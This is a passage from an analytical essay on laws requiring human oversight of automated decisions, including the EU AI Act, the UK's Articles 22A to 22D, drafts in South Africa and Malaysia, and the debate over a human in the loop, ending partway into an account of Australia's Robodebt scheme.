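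None of these laws removes the danger of applying a fixed rule to a misleading fact. People wrote the income limit in advance, anyone can explain it, and it leaves an official no discretion, but refusing the part-time worker was still a mistake.

### What the AI Act asks of human oversight

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk. With one exception, it does not require a human in the loop, though it is often described as doing so. Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, education, policing and public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) lists what the overseers must be able to do: understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output even against other evidence),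 interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign this oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

A human on the loop can satisfy all of that. Article 14 does not require a supervisor to approve each automated refusal before it goes out if she watches the stream of refusals, understands the system and can halt any of them. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, says a human need not be present but must be able to override. Similarly, under the European Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, an organisation cannot escape that class by placing a person between the system and the decision if that person cannot actually overturn the output.

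Bauer also points to a problem with enforcing such a standard. A regulator can see that a bank assigned someone to oversee its credit software and sent her on a course, but not whether she would notice a wrong refusal and dare to reverse it. The paper proposes that suppliers prove this ability by promising to pay if oversight fails, and it models mathematically how large a promise the courts would enforce. The paper is right that paperwork is poor evidence of ability, but its remedy is less convincing. Suppliers would pay only when someone established that oversight had failed, and a claimant who never learns why the decision went against her is unlikely to establish that.

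The exception is for remote biometric identification, in which a system matches people's faces or other physical traits against a database, usually at a distance and without their taking part. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks are meant to prevent the second person from simply countersigning. For example, if a railway station's cameras flagged a commuter as a wanted man, two officers would each have to compare the images before anyone stopped him. But EU or national law may lift the requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where two checks are considered disproportionate. Those authorities are among the most likely users of the technology, so the act's strictest human check may be least likely to apply in the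 cases where a wrong match would do the most harm.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, education, credit and law enforcement, now have until 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery, has until 2 August 2028. Until these duties apply, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the EU's main general rule on automated decisions about people.

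This will still be true of the housing claim afterwards. The AI Act lists systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, but its recitals exclude software that only executes rules written entirely by people. A program that compares earnings with an income limit probably does no more than that. Article 22 has no such exclusion, so data protection law could entitle the claimant to a human decision even if the AI Act doesn't require human oversight.

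### The UK's move from prohibition to safeguards

After leaving the EU, the UK kept the GDPR as domestic law, including Article 22. The old British text, reproduced in Fieldfisher's *Article 22*, matched the EU's apart from references to domestic law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (DUAA) replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) reports that these came into effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox also reports that Britain's data protection regulator suggests moving from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

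Before the change, a company that wanted software to reject job applicants had to show that automation was necessary for a contract, find a law that authorised it, or obtain consent that the applicants could freely refuse. Now it needs only one of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, which for a private employer may be its own legitimate interests, and must provide safeguards. Article 22C of the British version of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

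Two prohibitions remain. An organisation may not rely on automation alone for a decision that uses sensitive data, unless the person has given explicit consent or the decision meets a substantial public interest test and is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. It also may not rely on automation alone if its legal ground is a "recognised legitimate interest", one of a set of approved public-interest purposes that do not require it to weigh the effects on the people concerned. An organisation could therefore use software to refuse an ordinary housing claim far more freely than a disability claim that depends on medical records.

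The new text is stricter than the EU's in one respect. Article 22C gives the same minimum safeguards to everyone who receives a significant automated decision, even when a law authorised the automation. In that case, the GDPR leaves the details of the safeguards to the legislature. The gain for British claimants is modest, because the Data Protection Act 2018 already let them request reconsideration of automated decisions authorised by law.

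The UK gave up the requirement that a person decide first. Suppose software wrongly refuses 20 claims out of 1,000, and a quarter of the 20 people ask for a human. Even if the reviewer never makes a mistake, five people get their benefit and 15 do not. If the same reviewer had checked refusals before they were issued, all 20 would have been corrected, but the reviewer would have had to read every claim the software marked for refusal. The safeguards work for people who understand the letter, suspect an error and have the energy to pursue it. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee in November 2025 that the act and the government's optimism about AI had "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making", Computer Weekly reported. That is too strong as a description of the act's text, which keeps a right to human intervention,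 but it is much closer to the truth for people who never use that right.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so an organisation avoids even the safeguards if its reviewers are involved enough. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance that Britain's data protection regulator issued for consultation on 31 March, sets a fairly demanding standard for that involvement. The reviewer must assess every decision before the organisation applies it, be able and authorised to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take into account the data behind the output. Designing the system does not count as involvement, and neither does checking a sample, because no human is then involved in the unchecked decisions. Organisations should also record what the reviewer did.

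One of the ICO's examples is more lenient. A clocking-in system flags that an employee has been late a set number of times, and a human resources manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement. The manager looks only at the system's own records, as California's SB 947 also allows, so she may repeat the clock's error if it is wrong.

The guidance also narrows what counts as a decision. The ICO says a decision must involve more than applying a rule a person has already set, so a shop's system makes no decision when it rejects a type of payment card the owner chose not to accept. Read broadly, that could remove the housing refusal from Articles 22A to 22D altogether, because people set the income limit and the software merely applied it. The claimant would then lose the safeguards as well as the ban. But the same guidance lists refusing housing support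 among decisions with a legal effect, and the software did more than the shop's system does, since it gathered her earnings and treated one month as typical. Her case is probably covered, though an agency with thousands of automated refusals to defend would have a reason to argue otherwise.

Article 22D lets ministers make regulations declaring that there is, or is not, meaningful human involvement in a given type of case, and that a given type of decision does or does not have a similarly significant effect. Parliament must approve the regulations. They could require more of reviewers than the ICO does, or declare that a brief confirmation is enough. They may also add to the safeguards in Article 22C, but may not amend that article.

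Within months, a committee of members from both Houses of Parliament called for tighter law, including a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026), was published on 14 September 2026 after an inquiry of more than a year. The committee had heard evidence about workers flagged for disciplinary action without reasonable cause and about prisoner profiling that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people. In *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, Rijo (2026) counts 20 formal recommendations, including prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights and outright bans on some uses, such as inferring people's emotions.

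The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants stronger rules on automated decisions in the UK GDPR. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's announcement of its report, adds that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not meaningful involvement. Article 22A and the ICO's draft already lean toward this view. The committee's demand would change more if Parliament wrote the ICO's criteria into the statute, where a minister could not loosen them by regulation, but Rijo notes that the report drafts no clauses. The government had two months to respond. Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence, reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed without any commitments.

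### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission proposed a more limited loosening in November 2025, as part of a second Digital Omnibus on data law, separate from the amendment that postponed the AI Act. Its version of Article 22 would drop the wording about a right not to be subject to automated decisions and instead list the situations in which an organisation may make them, keeping the existing three. It would also specify that the contract exception can apply even if a person could have made the decision.

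EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that this shifts the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The new phrasing alone would change little, because full automation would remain unlawful outside the three situations. The clause on contracts matters more. At present a lender must show that automation is necessary, which is hard if loan officers could do the job. Under the proposal, the fact that loan officers could do it would no longer count against the lender. A lender could then let software refuse applicants and offer human review afterwards, much as in the UK. The clause would not help the housing agency, which has no contract with the claimant.

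Member states showed little enthusiasm for the proposed change to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, set out a revised version of the proposal for national delegates to examine a week later. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the first compromise no longer contained the change to Article 22 or the proposals to narrow the definition of personal data. A compromise text is a negotiating document, and the existing Article 22 stays in force unless the Council and the European Parliament both agree to change it.

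### Drafts in South Africa and Malaysia

South Africa has withdrawn its draft national AI policy. The government published the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) for comment on 10 April 2026. It was more a plan for later regulation than a set of rules, with requirements for unacceptable risks to come first and those for high-risk uses the following year. News24 journalists then found that some of the academic journals it cited did not exist. On 26 April the minister, Solly Malatsi, confirmed that the reference list contained fictitious sources and announced the withdrawal, saying that the failure had compromised the draft's "integrity and credibility", according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The likely cause was AI-written references that nobody had checked.

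A government notice formally retracted South Africa's April draft "in its entirety" on 12 June, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026), so the draft has no standing as policy. *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that a new version is due before the cabinet by March 2027 and that the public can comment only after that.

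South Africa has an older and stricter rule, which the collapse of its AI policy did not affect. Section 71 of the Protection of Personal Information Act, passed in 2013, prohibits decisions with legal or substantial effects that rest solely on automated processing intended to profile aspects of a person such as their creditworthiness, health or performance at work. It allows exceptions for contracts and for decisions governed by a law or code of conduct that protects the person's interests. The wording resembles the EU's 1995 directive and has the same limitation, because a program that only compares income with a threshold may not be producing a profile.

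Malaysia is preparing its first general law on AI. Its National AI Office published a consultation paper on 10 July 2026, summarised by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026). One of the paper's five principles is that AI systems must not "remove important decisions from human review". This is weaker than a ban on end-to-end automation for two reasons. First, the principle does not specify whether the review must come before the decision takes effect, so an appeal might be enough. Second, developers and deployers would only have to show "due regard" for the principles, which means applying them actively and in proportion to the system's context and likely impact. A company could do this and still conclude that its decisions did not need a person.

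The Malaysian paper's more specific duties depend on the risk of harm, and its baseline list of harms comes close to the narrow reading of "human life". It names death, bodily injury, unlawful deprivation of fundamental liberty and breach of any written law. Losing a job or a benefit is not on the list, though the list is not exhaustive and the final bill may add economic harms. As it stands, the part-time worker could rely on the list only by arguing that the agency broke the benefits statute when it refused her. That argument would be plausible in her case, but it would not help someone whom a bank had turned down lawfully but unreasonably. Canada's federal directive instead sets the human's role according to the impact of the decision.

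Gobind Singh Deo, the minister in charge, has since said that high-risk systems will face stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026). In October he expected to introduce the bill early in 2027, though Rahmat Lim & Partners had expected it in 2026. How strict the oversight duty is will depend on the bill's wording, particularly whether it requires a person to make the decision or only to be able to intervene.

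### The rules side by side

The table lists rules roughly from strictest to loosest, with unfinished proposals at the end. "Alone" means without a person judging the individual case before the decision takes effect.

| Rule | Status | What software may do alone | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerala High Court policy | In force since July 2025, district courts only | Nothing that amounts to a finding, order or judgment | Decide without AI; verify any permitted use, such as translation |
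| Indian Supreme Court committee's draft | Draft of June 2026 | Help with scheduling and similar tasks, under supervision | Hold the determining authority in every judicial decision |
| California, Arizona and Texas laws on health insurers | In force since January 2025, July 2026 and September 2025 | Approve care | Make any refusal based on medical necessity |
| Nuclear launch commitments | Political statements of 2022 and 2024 | Analyse warning data | Decide on any use of nuclear weapons |
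| AI Act, Article 14(5), biometric identification | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Suggest a match | Two people separately confirm it, unless law exempts the authority |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force since May 2018; proposed loosening absent from a Council draft | Decide if a contract, a law or explicit consent allows it | Otherwise take a real part in the decision |
| South Africa, section 71 | In force; the separate AI policy draft was withdrawn in 2026 | Decide without profiling, or under an exception | Otherwise take part in decisions based on a profile |
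| Germany, section 35a | In force since January 2017 | Decide if a law permits it and leaves no discretion or margin of assessment | Decide everything else |
| Finland, Administrative Procedure Act | In force since May 2023 | Apply rules that people wrote in advance | Assess whatever needs case-by-case consideration |
| French Constitutional Council ruling | Binding since June 2018 | Decide by an algorithm the authority controls and can explain | Validate changes to the rules; take part in answering appeals |
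| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Apply from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Decide, if other law allows it | Be able to understand, override and stop the system |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | In force since February 2026 | Make most decisions that do not use sensitive data | Intervene afterwards if the affected person asks |
| Malaysian AI bill | Consultation in July 2026; bill expected early 2027 | Not yet settled | Remain able to review important decisions, before or after |
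| Rules on autonomous weapons | Governments agreed in November 2026 to start work | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |

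## Why insist on a person at all?

Legislators who require a human in the loop rarely explain what they want that person to do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine possible purposes, including correcting errors, giving reasons, taking responsibility, slowing a system down and keeping somebody in a job. Most of the purposes that matter to a housing claimant fall under one of two arguments for requiring a person. The argument from results is that people will be harmed less if a human decides, which evidence could refute. The argument from principle is that organisations owe people a human decision on some matters even if software would make fewer mistakes.

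### The argument from results

The data scientist Cathy O'Neil describes how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, could not get federal housing assistance because she failed an automated background check that gathered its data from the web. The check had flagged her by mistake, and nobody noticed until one conscientious person looked into it. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells the story as perhaps the most powerful illustration of the case for such a right, which Huq goes on to reject.

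One such rescue doesn't justify a general rule. That takes four premises:

1. Decisions of this kind can do grave harm that nobody can fully undo.
2. Software makes mistakes, and it repeats the same mistake across thousands of cases.
3. A person would correct enough of those mistakes without adding too many new ones.
4. The harm this prevents matters more than the money and delay it costs.

The first three are empirical, though people can disagree about what counts as "grave" or "enough". The fourth is only partly empirical. An agency can count wrongful refusals and hours of caseworkers' time, but it can't determine by measurement how many days every claimant should wait so that one family avoids eviction.

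An appeal can fully undo the harm from some wrong decisions but not others. Back pay can make up for a month's missed benefit, but it can't recover a flat that the landlord has already let to someone else. Where an appeal would undo the harm, and the people affected do appeal, the argument from results gives little reason to insist on a person before the decision takes effect.

The second premise is probably the easiest to defend. The Joint Committee on Human Rights warned that AI's harms may happen "at a huge scale and very quickly". A caseworker who misreads back pay harms her own claimants, whereas software that misreads it harms everyone whose employer paid late. But a repeated mistake often has a single cause, which makes it cheap to correct. Citron points out in *Technological Due Process*, a 2008 article on automated government in the United States, that hiring an expert to unravel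 a benefits program is expensive in any one case, but the repair protects every later claimant at almost no extra cost. This supports having humans over the loop to audit the software more than it supports having a caseworker review every file.

But audits tend to find the errors an organisation worries about. Citron's example is the US no-fly list. If a terrorist boarded a plane, officials would investigate why the software had missed him, but they would probably not investigate if it flagged a four-year-old. An employee who had to approve each match could see without an audit that something was wrong with the child's match.

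The third premise depends on two rates. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong decisions that reviewers correct, and the false override rate is the share of its right decisions that they wrongly change. Reviewers reduce the total number of errors only if

catch rate × wrong decisions > false override rate × right decisions.

Suppose the housing software gets 20 claims in 1,000 wrong and caseworkers catch half of those errors. If they also wrongly change 1% of the 980 correct decisions, they fix 10 errors and introduce about 10 new ones, so the review adds expense and delay without reducing the total. If better software gets only two claims wrong, the same caseworkers fix one and still introduce about 10. The argument from results therefore weakens as software improves, unless the reviewers improve too or concentrate on claims where the software is likely to be wrong.

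Crootof and colleagues cite an audit of Michigan's automated search for unemployment fraud, which found that 93% of the accusations made by software alone were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a person took part. If the two groups of cases were similar, human involvement helped a great deal, but a 44% error rate is still far too high.

Counting errors also gives them equal weight. Wrongly approving ten housing claims costs the agency some money, but if it wrongly refuses ten, ten families may lose their homes. A legislature that cares more about the families can require a person to review only the refusals, as California, Arizona and Texas did for health insurers.

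### Dignity and being heard

The argument from principle has to hold even if software is more accurate than caseworkers. Suppose the software wrongly refuses two housing claims in 1,000 and caseworkers would wrongly refuse 30. If the part-time worker is one of the two, she might still object that nobody at the agency thought about her case.

The legal scholar Lee Bygrave, whom Crootof and colleagues cite, saw a similar concern behind the EU's restrictions on automated decisions. He warned in 2001 that people's "data shadows", the images of them in official records, might come to matter more than the people themselves. On this view, an agency that decides from records alone treats the claimant as an object it has measured. She has no chance to describe her own situation, so the decision rests on the agency's record of her as a woman who earns 2,700 a month.

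The strong form of the argument holds that human attention is itself a mark of respect. A person must therefore make the original decision, because an appeal comes only after the agency has treated the claimant as a record. In the weak form, the person matters for what they can do, such as listening to the claimant's explanation and fitting the decision to her circumstances. A prompt hearing after the refusal could achieve that. In principle, software could too, if it asked her about the jump in her income and understood the answer.

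Huq doubts that a human decision is more dignified than an automated one. A claimant must let a powerful stranger examine her failings, and that official may dislike her or rush her. He suggests that benefit recipients, who already face stigma, might prefer a machine. Some users of the therapy chatbot Woebot found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. He also observes that American defendants usually speak through lawyers, which suggests to him that the law protects their choice of representative more than personal participation.

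These are good objections to forcing every claimant through an interview, but they are weaker against a right to an interview that she can decline. A bigger problem for the dignity argument is that most human-in-the-loop rules don't provide for an interview. A caseworker can comply by reading the file and confirming the refusal without speaking to the woman, who would get the same letter as before. If being heard is what matters, the law must require the agency to ask her something before it decides.

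### Do people find automated decisions less fair?

In general surveys, many people object to automated decisions. In 2018 the Pew Research Center surveyed 4,594 American adults for *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms*. It found that 56% thought it unacceptable for software to score the risk posed by people up for parole, 57% to screen job applicants' CVs, and 68% to calculate a personal finance score from many kinds of consumer data.

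People are less hostile to automated decisions when researchers describe a particular one. For *In AI We Trust?* (2020), Araujo and colleagues gave a national sample of 958 people in the Netherlands scenarios about the media, health and justice. Respondents had mixed views on whether automated decision-making was fair in general, but often rated specific decisions by AI at least as highly as those of human experts.

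*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) examines why people prefer a human judge. In two experiments, participants thought proceedings before an AI judge were less fair than the same proceedings before a human one. The gap shrank if the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision that was easier to interpret. It seemed to come more from doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than from a belief that the parties had less chance to speak. If so, much of the apparent support for the argument from principle is really support for the argument from results, and people might drop it once they trusted the software.

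Crootof and colleagues report that participants in an experiment by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman found legal decisions less legitimate as AI's role in them grew. But participants cared far more about whether someone had gathered the data for that particular decision or a third party had aggregated it. Having a caseworker approve refusals based on data bought from a third party would not address this larger concern.

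These four studies predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the attitudes they describe may have changed since. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on Huq's article, raises the possibility that the public will eventually call for decisions by AI.

Even if public preferences were stable, they would be an uncertain guide to policy. Crootof and colleagues note that adding a person may make a decision seem more legitimate whether or not the person's explanation is accurate. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title term for reassuring people with phrases such as "human in the loop" when nobody has shown that the human has any effect. Following public preferences can also lead to worse results. Huq recounts that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up an effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes after community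 pressure, and that people choosing where to dig found far fewer defective pipes.

### Reasons a person can contest

Citron is concerned with due process, the American constitutional guarantee that the state will follow fair procedures before it takes away someone's life, liberty or property. It normally entitles people to notice of what the government intends and why, and to a chance to answer. She found benefits systems that gave neither. Software in California and Texas had ended people's benefits without prior notice. Some systems kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step (an audit trail), so even the agency could not reconstruct why payments had stopped, and claimants had no stated reasons to rebut.

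Citron's remedies are narrower than a ban on full automation. She wants every system to produce an audit trail, and she wants hearing officers to be trained in automation bias and to explain in detail how far they relied on the computer. Software could produce the audit trail without a person deciding each claim.

A program might even give better reasons than a person would. If it applies an income limit, it can report exactly what it did: it found earnings of 2,700, compared them with 1,500 and refused the claim. A caseworker may decide on instinct and think of a justification afterwards. Requiring a human signature doesn't solve this. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a tool planned in Nevada that would draft rulings on disputed unemployment claims from hearing transcripts and documents, cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would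 review each draft and either sign or revise it. The claimant would get written reasons and the name of a responsible official, but that official might never have weighed the evidence and might have to reread the draft to explain why he had disbelieved her.

The claimant therefore needs an accurate statement of reasons and somebody with the power to respond when she disputes them. An appeal can provide both. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes a right, modelled on due process, to contest AI decisions. This right would supplement rules that govern whole systems in advance.

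An appeal may still come too late. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a state stopped welfare payments, because a recipient might have nothing to live on while she waited. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it let the government stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing afterwards, partly because those benefits did not depend on financial need. The right time for a hearing therefore depends on what the person will live on in the meantime. An agency can avoid the problem by continuing to pay until it has decided the appeal. But a new claimant, such as the part-time worker, has no payments to continue, so this helps her only if the agency pays her provisionally.

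### Someone who answers for the outcome

People who suffer a wrong usually want somebody to answer for it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that this may be impossible when a machine learns for itself. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. But neither can predict, even in principle, how a learning machine will behave, so Matthias concluded that neither can fairly be blamed. Society must then either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or live with harms for which nobody is responsible.

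The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon kills civilians, its programmers may not have foreseen the attack, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow believed that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

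Requiring a person to approve each decision guarantees a signature, which appears to close the gap but can put the blame in the wrong place. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined well-known accidents in automated systems and their press coverage, including the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. She concluded that people may blame a human operator who had only limited control over what happened. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, an operator who serves as a "moral crumple zone" absorbs the blame and protects the technology and those who designed it, bought it and decided how to use it.

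Crootof and colleagues would hold the person in the loop responsible only if that person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A caseworker who has twenty seconds for each file and can't see the payslips lacks the time and the information. When any of the four is missing, requiring a person in the loop may reduce accountability. Wilson and colleagues quote the researcher Ben Green, who warns that oversight rules let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm.

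The gap is also narrower than it first seems. Software that compares earnings with an income limit does exactly what its programmers wrote, so Matthias's argument doesn't apply to it. Even when a system is unpredictable, an organisation chose to use it, and the law can make that organisation pay without proof that any individual was at fault, much as employers pay for the negligence of their staff. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm, and complains that developers are too free to pass liability on to deployers.

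For benefits, loans and jobs, then, accountability mainly requires a liable organisation and a way to bring a claim, both of which work after the decision. Sparrow's argument is harder to answer this way because compensation is a poor response to an unlawful killing. If he is right that someone must answer personally for each death, a person has to choose the target before the weapon fires.

### Mercy and unforeseen cases

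People write rules with ordinary cases in mind. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion. That assumption is reasonable for nearly everyone, but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. A doctor who knows about the refusal can disregard the estimate.

Citron concludes that agencies should not automate a policy that lets people raise circumstances the software cannot anticipate, or one under which an official "may" do something, since that word signals that the legislature wanted someone to use discretion. She also worries that automation will change the policies themselves. She cites Rochelle Hahn of Massachusetts Legal Services, who said that technology specialists in the state had dissuaded officials from adopting benefits policies that would be difficult and expensive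 to automate. In *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), Citron and Ryan Calo argue that agencies should adopt such tools only when the tools strengthen the basis of the agencies' legitimacy, which includes the expertise and flexibility for which legislatures gave them power.

Officials can also use their discretion to favour people they like. Citron concedes that a prejudiced official would harm one group more consistently than a programming error, which is likely to help some people and hurt others at random. She proposes having software list the factors an official should consider and require the official to record how much weight each one received. This would expose some prejudice, though a careful official could still fill in the form without revealing it.

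Huq objects that nobody is entitled to mercy, so the hope of it cannot support a right. That is true of the outcome, but a claimant who has no right to have a debt waived may still have a right to have her request considered by someone who can waive it. A system without that power cannot consider her request in this way, however accurate it is.

His argument is stronger where the legislature deliberately allowed no exceptions, because the case for discretion applies only where the law gives officials some. If everyone with an income above 1,500 must be refused, a caseworker cannot lawfully show mercy. If she noticed the part-time worker's back pay, she would be correcting a factual error, which belongs to the argument from results.

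Mercy can often come after a decision. A pardon follows a conviction, and an agency can cancel a debt months after demanding it. But a person needs to consider the circumstances before the decision when the harm would be permanent, as with deportation to a dangerous country, or when the people who most need an exception are too ill or frightened to ask for one.

### Officials who can refuse

One reason to insist on a person is that a person can refuse an order. In June 1940 Aristides de Sousa Mendes, Portugal's consul in Bordeaux, defied his government's orders and issued visas to thousands of refugees fleeing the German advance. Software applying the same orders would have turned many of them away. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on autonomous weapons, argues that a dictator who orders troops to attack their own people risks that they will refuse, and would run no such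 risk with machines.

Officials can refuse just orders too. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, stopped issuing marriage licences after the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples had a right to marry. An automated system would have issued them. The power to refuse is therefore valuable only if officials' refusals tend to do more good than harm. Wrongly refusing an order may be easier to correct than wrongly obeying one, at least in a country with working courts. A judge jailed Davis for contempt and her deputies began issuing licences within days, whereas refugees turned away at a border may have no court to go to.

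Huq comes close to this argument when he considers human involvement as a source of friction. If every use of a state power needs a person's time, the state will use the power less, and he accepts that this might justify keeping people involved in lethal drone strikes. He also sees some appeal in leaving officials room to second-guess those who make the law. But he thinks whether friction is good depends on what it slows down, and that a constitution can provide for second thoughts through other institutions. A government intent on injustice could also repeal the requirement or appoint officials who will sign anything.

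Of all the arguments from principle, this one most clearly requires a person to be involved before a decision takes effect, because afterward nobody can refuse to carry it out. It also requires many people. If a single official can approve 10,000 deportations with one click, there is one opportunity for refusal, but if 200 officials must each examine 50 files, there are 200.

### Huq's case against the right

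Huq argues more broadly that people who demand a human decision compare machines with an idealised human. Critics call machine learning a black box, but nobody can look inside a caseworker's mind either. Asked why she refused a claim, she may not know or may not say. An investigator can rerun software with a single fact changed, for instance by replacing 2,700 with 900, and see whether the answer changes, but cannot rerun a caseworker's decision this way.

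Human judgment is also inconsistent. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal judges no longer had to follow the sentencing guidelines, which Huq regards as a simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then increased sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. This is good evidence that discretion allows bias, but it doesn't show that sentences became less accurate, because there is no correct sentence to measure them against. Huq's evidence on accuracy comes mostly from predictions of reoffending, where several studies found that predictions became less accurate when officials overrode a risk tool.

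He is no more hopeful about limiting review to people who have lost something. For every Catherine Taylor with a genuine grievance, he imagines an "Elizabeth Taylor" whom the software rightly refused and who appeals anyway. Reviewers can't easily tell them apart, and wealth or education may predict who appeals better than merit does. Each mistaken reversal does harm, for example by using money that could have gone to someone in need. But part of this objection supports a human in the loop, because if the wrong people appeal, that is a reason to have a person check every refusal beforehand, though this would cost more.

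Huq tentatively proposes replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a system that uses sound data and meets the industry's usual standards. This might do little for Catherine Taylor, because Huq would ask whether the system that classified her was flawed, not whether it made a mistake in her case. He points out that criminal law also tolerates some wrongful convictions. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because courts still let an individual prisoner appeal, and they don't dismiss proof of his innocence on the ground that the overall error rate is acceptable.

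Huq also limits his conclusion to decisions made in large numbers, with enough historical data to support good predictions, and he considers machines unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component. A person would probably still decide on a hardship waiver. Solove and Matsumi (2023) would make that exception much larger. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, they respond to the claim that flawed human judgment justifies using machines, and argue that it overlooks the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. If they are right, a lower error rate does not settle whether a person or a machine should decide.

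Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees with Huq that the right in Article 22 has failed to secure either accuracy or dignity. But he wants more human involvement before, after and above the loop, so that people can shape and contest automated decisions. That could meet most of the demands for reasons, accountability and a hearing. It would do less for a refugee at a consulate whose only hope is that the official handling the application will disobey.

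## What happened when public bodies took the human out?

Much of the evidence on what happens when public bodies remove people from decision-making comes from official inquiries into three welfare systems. Australia let software calculate debts and notify the people who supposedly owed them, and Michigan let software decide who had committed fraud. In the Netherlands, officials took part throughout and families still faced ruin, so that case tests whether having a person involved is enough.

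None of this shows how often automation fails, because governments investigate failures far more than successes. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a paper by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues at Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, mentions a system that had for many years let benefit claimants report their earnings online or by phone and then set each fortnight's payment automatically. That system attracted no comparable inquiry, but this doesn't prove it worked well, since it may have made mistakes that nobody discovered. The inquiries are better evidence of how these particular failures happened, and of whether a person could have stopped them.

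### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt was the media's name for a scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. From 2016, software at the Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax office figures were annual. If someone did not supply the fortnightly figures, the software spread the reported total evenly over the period of employment, a method called income averaging. It then recalculated the benefit and claimed the difference as a debt.

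Suppose a casual worker stays on one employer's books all year. She earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when she claims a benefit of A$600. Under simplified rules, she may earn A$200 a fortnight freely, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. She earned nothing while she was claiming, so she was entitled to the full A$600 every time. The tax office's record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income her benefit would be

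600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = 200.

The software therefore calculates that the department overpaid her by A$400 in each of 13 fortnights and raises a debt of A$5,200, although she owes nothing. Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned the same amount every fortnight. The economist Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later royal commission, explained on the blog Austaxpolicy that such steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours. They are especially unlikely for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

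The scheme removed the compliance officer who used to investigate each discrepancy. That officer asked the person for payslips and, if those did not settle the matter, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. As Meers and colleagues explain, officers could average annual earnings only after they had tried "every possible means" of finding the real figures. The new system averaged earnings by default when people did not respond, and people had to find and enter their own pay records, going back as far as six years. Many never received the letter because they had left the benefits system and had no reason to keep their address up to date.

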